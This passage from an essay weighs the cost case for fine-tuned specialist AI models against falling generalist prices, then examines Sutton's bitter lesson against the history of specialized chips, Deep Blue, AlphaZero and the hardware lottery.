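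Prices may not keep falling this fast. Du finds no steady trend in the prices of flagship models, and the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Google's have tripled each year. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that customers will spend more in total once AI companies have public shareholders who want profits. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that running a model with a trillion weights will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a fall of only about 37 percent a year, and Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass on all the savings. But the forecast assumes a fixed model size, so it excludes savings from smaller models that learn to do the same work.

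Actual prices give similar break-even volumes. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, reports that customers effectively paid $1.94 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.052 for a small Qwen model. The first column of results below uses these prices for tasks of 5,000 tokens, assuming that a fine-tuned small model costs no more to run than an ordinary one. The other two columns use costs from Wang's 2026 experiment with caregiver scheduling, where the generalist was the cheap GPT-5.4-nano. One uses the largest saving that Wang's figures allow, and the other uses the smallest. In every case the specialist costs $20,000 to make.

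| Yearly fall in the generalist's price | Sonnet 4 replaced by a small model | Caregiver scheduling, largest saving | Caregiver scheduling, smallest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.3 million tasks | 1.6 million | 12 million |
| 3.4-fold | 2.9 million | 3.6 million | 27 million |
| 10-fold | 5.4 million | 6.8 million | 51 million |

With up to 1,000 decisions per shift, as few as 3,600 shifts a year could produce 3.6 million decisions, so even a medium-sized company may reach these volumes. The last column is less promising because GPT-5.4-nano may already be so cheap that a specialized model can save only about $1.50 per thousand decisions.

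Prices also fall in jumps, which the smooth formula doesn't show. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which it recommends for sorting and routing requests. It costs about 75 percent less to run than Haiku 4.5, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*. For work that cost a dollar on Haiku 4.5, a specialized model at a fifth of the price would have saved 80 cents. Haiku 5.5 does the same work for about 25 cents, so the specialized model now saves only about 5 cents.

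### When the specialist changes too

The formula keeps the specialist's running cost constant. Cheaper hardware would lower that cost too, but this makes little difference. If the specialist's cost also fell tenfold a year, the break-even volume in the first example would drop from 5.8 million tasks to 4.8 million. Even a specialist that cost nothing to run would need 4.6 million. The generalist's price falls 90 percent in the first year, so most of the specialist's possible savings come early.

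The owner has to remake the specialist to benefit from better models as well as better hardware. Suppose the owner does this every year, and the running costs of both the specialist and the generalist fall by 90% each year. In the first year, the owner needs about 5.9 million tasks to recover the $20,000 spent on the specialist. In the second year, each task saves only a tenth as much, so recovering another $20,000 takes 59 million tasks. If the owner can reuse the examples and tests and spend only $2,000, it still takes 5.9 million. Yearly replacement therefore makes sense only if remaking the specialist gets much cheaper or the owner has many more tasks.

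Many companies have more tasks each year. OpenRouter's traffic grew more than thirtyfold a year between early 2024 and late 2026. If a company's use grew tenfold a year, as fast as the price fell in the first example, it could start with only 2.3 million tasks a year and still recover the $20,000.

A generalist working as an agent may also use more tokens per task. Gartner estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many as an ordinary chatbot. In *Generative to Agentic AI*, Schneider (2025) suggests that a model fine-tuned for a subject may do better than an agent that lacks the necessary knowledge, and use less computation. If the generalist needs ten times as many tokens and the specialist doesn't, its starting price rises from one cent to ten, and the break-even volume falls from 5.8 million to about 480,000.

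However, these savings are small next to the cost of mistakes. At the start of the first example, the specialist saves $0.0095 per task. If it makes one more error per hundred tasks than the generalist, and each error costs a dollar to fix, the extra errors cost $0.01 per task, which is more than the saving.

### What buyers choose

Some buyers are looking for cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the technology executive Matt Rogers calls the risk that companies will switch to open-source language models "existential". Those are mostly cheaper general-purpose models.

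So far, price has had a fairly weak effect on which models people use. *State of AI* found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That comparison mixes price with quality, because better models usually cost more. For models of similar capability, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent lower price goes with about 7 percent more usage. Capability mattered much more, since an advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a version's share roughly ninefold.

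Fine-tuned models have a small share of this market. From mid-2024 on, Zhang and colleagues could match 81 to 97 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to models with published test results. The rest went mostly to fine-tuned models from the open-source community and to small, untested models. The ten best-selling model versions typically accounted for 88 percent of revenue. But these figures leave out companies that run specialized models on their own hardware or rent them directly from a cloud provider, so specialized models are probably more common than they appear here.

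OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of text. The economist Andrey Fradkin explains in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that they can name other models as fallbacks. Even so, customers take time to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the shift to a better model takes five and a half weeks to get halfway. They expect large companies with negotiated contracts and carefully tested systems to take longer. For those companies, the price of a general model falls more slowly in practice, so a specialized model has longer to pay for itself.

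How long a model stays competitive also depends on the task. In programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a frontier version loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play, this takes seven months. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline at all, perhaps because older models already translate well enough for most customers. A company might therefore be able to use a specialized translation model for years, but it would have to recover the cost of a specialized programming model within months.

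## Whether the bitter lesson contradicts hardware history

A specialized model that loses to the next general one fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back on 70 years of AI research, he concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chip industry has moved in the opposite direction since the mid-2000s, turning increasingly from CPUs to specialized chips, and AI companies are among the biggest buyers of those chips.

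### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's argument depends on the cost of each calculation continuing to fall exponentially. This is a broader version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If researchers treat their supply of computation as fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways they can improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available, and researchers whose methods can use it gain an advantage.

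Sutton thinks AI researchers have repeatedly put what they know about a subject into a program, which was satisfying and helped at first. In his account, progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from someone who scaled up search or learning instead. Search means trying a great many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves, and learning means adjusting a system to fit data or experience. Sutton considers these the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computation.

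In chess, most researchers wanted programs to use human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. About 20 years later, programs beat top Go players by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how one sound follows another, beat those that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other hand-designed features. Modern networks learn their own features, and their designers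 build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image.

Sutton accepts that a developer could combine human knowledge with heavy computation, but he argues that in practice the two compete. Developers who work on one have less time for the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method until it no longer scales well.

### A general method, a general model and a general chip

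Companies have profited from building circuits for a single task, even though this seems to be the mistake that Sutton warned AI researchers about. The slowdown in CPU improvement encouraged these companies, and it also seems to cast doubt on Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper.

Much of this conflict comes from the word "general", which can describe a method, a model or a chip. A method is general if developers can apply it to many problems with little change. A model is general if the same weights handle many kinds of task. A chip is general if it runs almost any program reasonably well. An AI system can be general in one of these ways and narrow in another.

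| System | Method | What the finished system does | Chips that do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Search, which works for many games | Plays chess | Custom chess chips |
| AlphaZero | Search and learning from self-play | Plays one game with each trained network | TPUs, designed for neural networks |
| A current language model | Next-token prediction, then reinforcement learning | Handles many kinds of task | GPUs, TPUs and similar chips |

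Deep Blue had the most specialized hardware of the three. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that 480 custom chips supplied most of its computing power. IBM put 16 of them in each of 30 connected computers, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second. The chips were useless for anything but chess, and they weren't needed for long. By 2002 and 2003, programs on ordinary computers were drawing matches against top players, and in 2006 one beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. At that period's growth rate of 52 percent a year, CPUs became about 28 times as fast between 1997 and 2005. Better chess software also helped, but it still relied on search, a general method that remained useful long after the specialized chips were no longer needed.

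AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. DeepMind used the same method for all three but trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, also learned 57 Atari games. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's description of MuZero as a general framework for training specialized intelligences. Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't tried to make one agent play everything, and that nothing in the idea prevents it.

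A language model is general in both method and abilities, but it runs on specialized chips. In the most extreme case, Taalas built a model into a chip that can't run any other base model.

Sutton's claim is about methods, and all three systems use general ones. A specialized chip can strengthen such a method by providing more computation for the same money. Sutton mentions Deep Blue's special hardware and doesn't treat it as an exception.

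The claim also doesn't settle whether one model should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for specialized systems, agree with the bitter lesson, but they distinguish knowledge of a domain from specialization in it. As computation grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero supports the distinction, because it had far less built-in chess knowledge than Deep Blue, yet its chess network was just as narrow. To find out whether that narrowness helped, DeepMind would have had to train one network on chess, shogi and Go and compare the results at equal computation.

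Sutton doesn't expect a single model to do everything either. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he predicted "a single design" but many minds. Javed, his former student, added that each mind would learn different things from its own experience, since no system can learn everything. The best-known advocate of general methods therefore expects them to produce something like specialists.

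### How much the winners knew

Deep Blue is also a less clear victory for computation than Sutton suggests. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. For example, it gave a rook a bonus for being on an open file, a column of the board with no pawn in the rook's way. If there was a pawn in the way but it could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half that bonus. Deep Blue's designers considered this second rule critical in the second game against Kasparov.

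The design team's account supports Nielsen. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five factors in Deep Blue's success. Three concern search: the single-chip search engine, the many chips working in parallel, and a strong emphasis on searching some lines of play more deeply than others. The other two are a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmasters' games. Hsu recalls that the team first emphasized search speed. For the later chip, they made speed secondary to fitting everything onto it, including evaluation rules from chess books. They also allowed for external programmable hardware (FPGAs) so that they could correct weaknesses found after manufacture.

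Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero later did without such rules, as Sutton's argument would predict, but objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. A company that has to recover the cost of a specialized model within a year or two may therefore do well to use expert knowledge now, even if a general method is certain to win in the end.

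Some kinds of knowledge may keep their value for much longer. Turning a molecule around doesn't change its energy, and a designer can build this symmetry into a network so that it doesn't have to learn it from examples of the same molecule in different positions. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning without such symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende adds that combining this kind of knowledge with learning also drove progress in protein folding, and suggests that the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. AlphaFold's success owed a lot to knowledge of proteins, which complicates Goldfeder and colleagues' use of proteins as an example.

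Nielsen also thinks Sutton chose the cases selectively. Nobody makes a pocket calculator out of a neural network, because people understand arithmetic well enough to write exact rules for it. If we stop calling a problem AI once it can be solved with exact rules, the remaining problems will favor learning. Language models can now write the code for a calculator, but the result is a program that follows exact rules. A general method can produce a specialized tool that is better for its job than the model that wrote it.

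### Whether language models fit the lesson

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they also depend on human knowledge, though in a different way from Deep Blue. Many AI researchers regard them as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, but Sutton has doubts about this.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. The supply of human text is limited. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make language models one more knowledge-heavy approach that lost.

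A language model in its first stage of training learns to predict what a person would write. Sutton's other objection is that this gives the model no goal in the world and no way to tell whether a statement is right. In reinforcement learning, an agent can discover from its rewards that it was wrong. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it. Sutton and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any model that no amount of training can prepare a model for everything in advance. A model used in an office, for example, would have to learn about that office's clients on the job.

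Developers can have models write more training data, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this was "a big mistake". Javed objects that people still have to decide which data is good. This objection is weaker where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known and a program can work out their consequences without observing the world. AI models' perfect scores at the 2026 maths Olympiad therefore don't refute Sutton's position, although they show how far models that began with human text can go.

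Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that human text gives a model a useful start for learning from experience. A network with random weights would never solve an Olympiad problem by chance, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. Patel borrows a comparison of human text to fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but people couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also started from human games. AlphaZero later surpassed it without using human games, but AlphaGo was already better than any person.

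Sutton answered this in the interview. He said nothing in principle prevents a developer from starting with human knowledge and then scaling up, but in his experience people become attached to the knowledge and lose to those who don't use it. That is a claim about researchers' habits, and AI companies have at least partly avoided this problem by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning since 2024.

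Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that language models fall short of Sutton's ideal, since people write the text, select the examples and design the reinforcement learning tasks, but he doubts that anyone can reach it. Go is a simple, closed world, so AlphaZero's success there is weak evidence about learning from scratch in the real one. Animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already shaped its brain, and Karpathy calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution".

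Sutton is now trying to build the alternative. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton and Javed started the company in Toronto. It is named after a design Sutton presented in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In this design, every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. Most weights would barely change with each new example, so the system should forget less of what it has learned. Sutton and Javed hope to have a much better form of continual learning within a couple of years, so there isn't yet a large system to compare with language models.

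Sutton expects a more general method to replace language models, while Patel expects developers to reach a similar method by building on them. Neither outcome would bring back hand-built specialists. But if every copy of a model kept learning on the job, copies in different jobs would gradually become specialists.

### Methods that suit the available chips

A method can't benefit from cheap computation if the available chips run it badly. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google and Cohere, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

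Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By 1989, researchers had combined convolution with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight. But CPUs did the multiplications mostly one after another, which made large networks impractically slow. Companies tried to sell special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost of development. Meanwhile, people bought GPUs for video games, and in the 2000s researchers found that the same chips suited neural networks. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

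General learning methods therefore existed long before they succeeded, and their success depended partly on a specialized chip that another industry had paid for. Sutton's account obscures this by treating computation as a single resource that gets steadily cheaper for everyone.

Specialized chips can also hold back new methods. Hooker cites capsule networks, a computer vision method meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers focused on the large matrix multiplications in ordinary networks. A new chip pays off only if people use it for several years, so designers tend to favor methods that are already popular.

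Sutton's continual learners might have a similar problem. Batching saves money only when users share the same weights. If every user's copy of a model like Kimi had learned something different, the chips might have to read 500 gigabytes of weights separately for each user instead of once for everyone. Developers might avoid this by storing what each copy has learned in a small adapter, but Sutton wants learning to change the whole network.

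Nobody can rerun the history of AI with different chips, so it is difficult to say how much the hardware lottery explains. Methods also influence hardware. Google designed its TPU after neural networks had already begun to succeed, which shows that a promising method can attract the hardware it needs. Hooker's examples explain when deep learning succeeded better than they show that another method should have succeeded instead. Hooker has also acted on her doubts about ever-larger models. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her new company, Adaption Labs, is trying to build AI systems that need less computing power.

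### Where the extra computation comes from

If computation now gets cheaper largely because of specialized chips, the general methods Sutton favors depend on specialization in hardware. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips, estimates how much of the improvement comes from smaller transistors and how much from design.

The study starts with a 12-nanometer chip and asks how much faster the same design would run if a factory made it with a 3-nanometer process, three generations later. The traditional expectation is an eightfold gain. In a typical case for language models, the older chip spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent on moving data to and from memory, and 10 percent on operations where it mostly waits. The newer process fits about 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same space and runs them about 2.2 times as fast, so the arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. The data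 movement doesn't speed up at all, because the speed of the memory doesn't depend on the process used for the processor. If the waiting falls with the square root of the extra space, one of the assumptions in the study, it speeds up about 2.6-fold. As a fraction of the original, the new running time is

0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6 ≈ 0.34

The chip is therefore only about 2.9 times as fast. Going from 7 to 3 nanometers gives just 1.45 times the speed.

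The study then tests what design can do without smaller transistors. Galileo, a simulated 12-nanometer chip, leaves out GPU circuits that AI rarely needs, such as those for very precise numbers. It also sends data to the arithmetic units before they request it. In the simulations, it outperformed Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 and 5-nanometer H100. A simulation avoids many difficulties of a real product, so this result is better evidence of what is possible than of what a company could sell.

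Evidence from real chips supports this. The GB300 served 24 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the older H200, but both use versions of the same 5-nanometer process, so smaller transistors can explain very little of the gap. Apart from the difference in configuration, most of the gap came from changes that suit AI in particular, including numbers stored in fewer bits and faster links between chips.

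AI computation is growing because companies are buying far more chips, as well as because chips are improving. Nielsen predicted that organizations would become willing to pay millions of dollars to train a network. Buying more chips gives developers more computation without making each calculation cheaper, so it helps only those who can afford it.

Gains from specialization may also run out. A designer can remove an unnecessary circuit only once, and after shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, can halve them only twice more. Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital to expect computation to keep doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold improvement in ten years. That pace will be hard to maintain if chip design stops contributing.

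### Whether the rate of improvement explains both histories

One idea might explain both the bitter lesson and the return to specialized chips. The general option wins while the resource it relies on improves quickly, and specialization gains when that improvement slows. CPUs relied on smaller and faster transistors, while general AI methods rely on computation.

Suppose a specialist starts out *A* times as good as the general option and then stays the same, while the general option improves by a fraction *g* each year. The specialist's lead lasts

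ln *A* / ln(1 + *g*) years

A tenfold lead lasts 5.5 years if the general option improves by 52 percent a year, as CPUs once did, and about 30 years if it improves by 8 percent. Similarly, in AI research, if expert knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computation, and computation doubles every 18 months, that advantage disappears after about five years. Many research projects are shorter than that, which helps explain why researchers kept choosing to use expert knowledge.

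The idea fits Deep Blue, whose chips lost their advantage within a decade while CPUs were improving quickly. It also explains why chip buyers later turned to specialized designs. But CPU progress is a poor guide to which AI methods will succeed. CPUs slowed in the mid-2000s, which should have made hand-built knowledge more valuable in AI. Instead, deep learning took over within about ten years, because GPUs gave it the computation that CPUs could not. The CPU slowdown encouraged investment in specialized chips, and those chips helped general AI methods. Predicting specialized AI models because Moore's law has slowed therefore confuses the progress of general chips with the computation available to AI.

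The assumption that the specialist stays the same also fails for many AI models. It is reasonable for a finished chip, and perhaps for a program full of hand-written rules. But a developer can retrain a protein model with built-in symmetries whenever more computation becomes available. If that model improves as fast as a general one, it keeps its lead. By this reasoning, the bitter lesson applies to knowledge that prevents a system from using more computation, and much less to knowledge that helps it use computation well.

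Even in hardware, the rate of CPU improvement only partly explains why companies built specialized chips. Companies sold millions of graphics chips in the 1990s, while CPUs were improving very quickly. Games gained so much from these chips, and had so many buyers, that the chips paid for themselves before CPUs could catch up. In the same decade, IBM built Deep Blue's chips for the prestige of beating a world chess champion.

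It is also hard to know in advance which resource will matter. For language models it could be data. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's view that an age of scaling lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that a new age of research would follow. If more computation starts to bring smaller gains, the rate-of-improvement idea implies that specialized AI will benefit. But researchers might respond by finding another general method, as Sutton is trying to do. AI models have kept improving quickly in 2026, so the slowdown may not have come yet.

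Finally, both histories depend on human expertise being scarce. Adding expert knowledge to a program takes people's time, which doesn't get cheaper as chips improve. Patel asked Sutton what would happen once AI systems could do the research themselves. The supply of expertise would then grow with computation, and it might make sense to have millions of AI researchers design a careful solution for each problem. Sutton doubted this, because AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by using less outside knowledge. But he also called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years.
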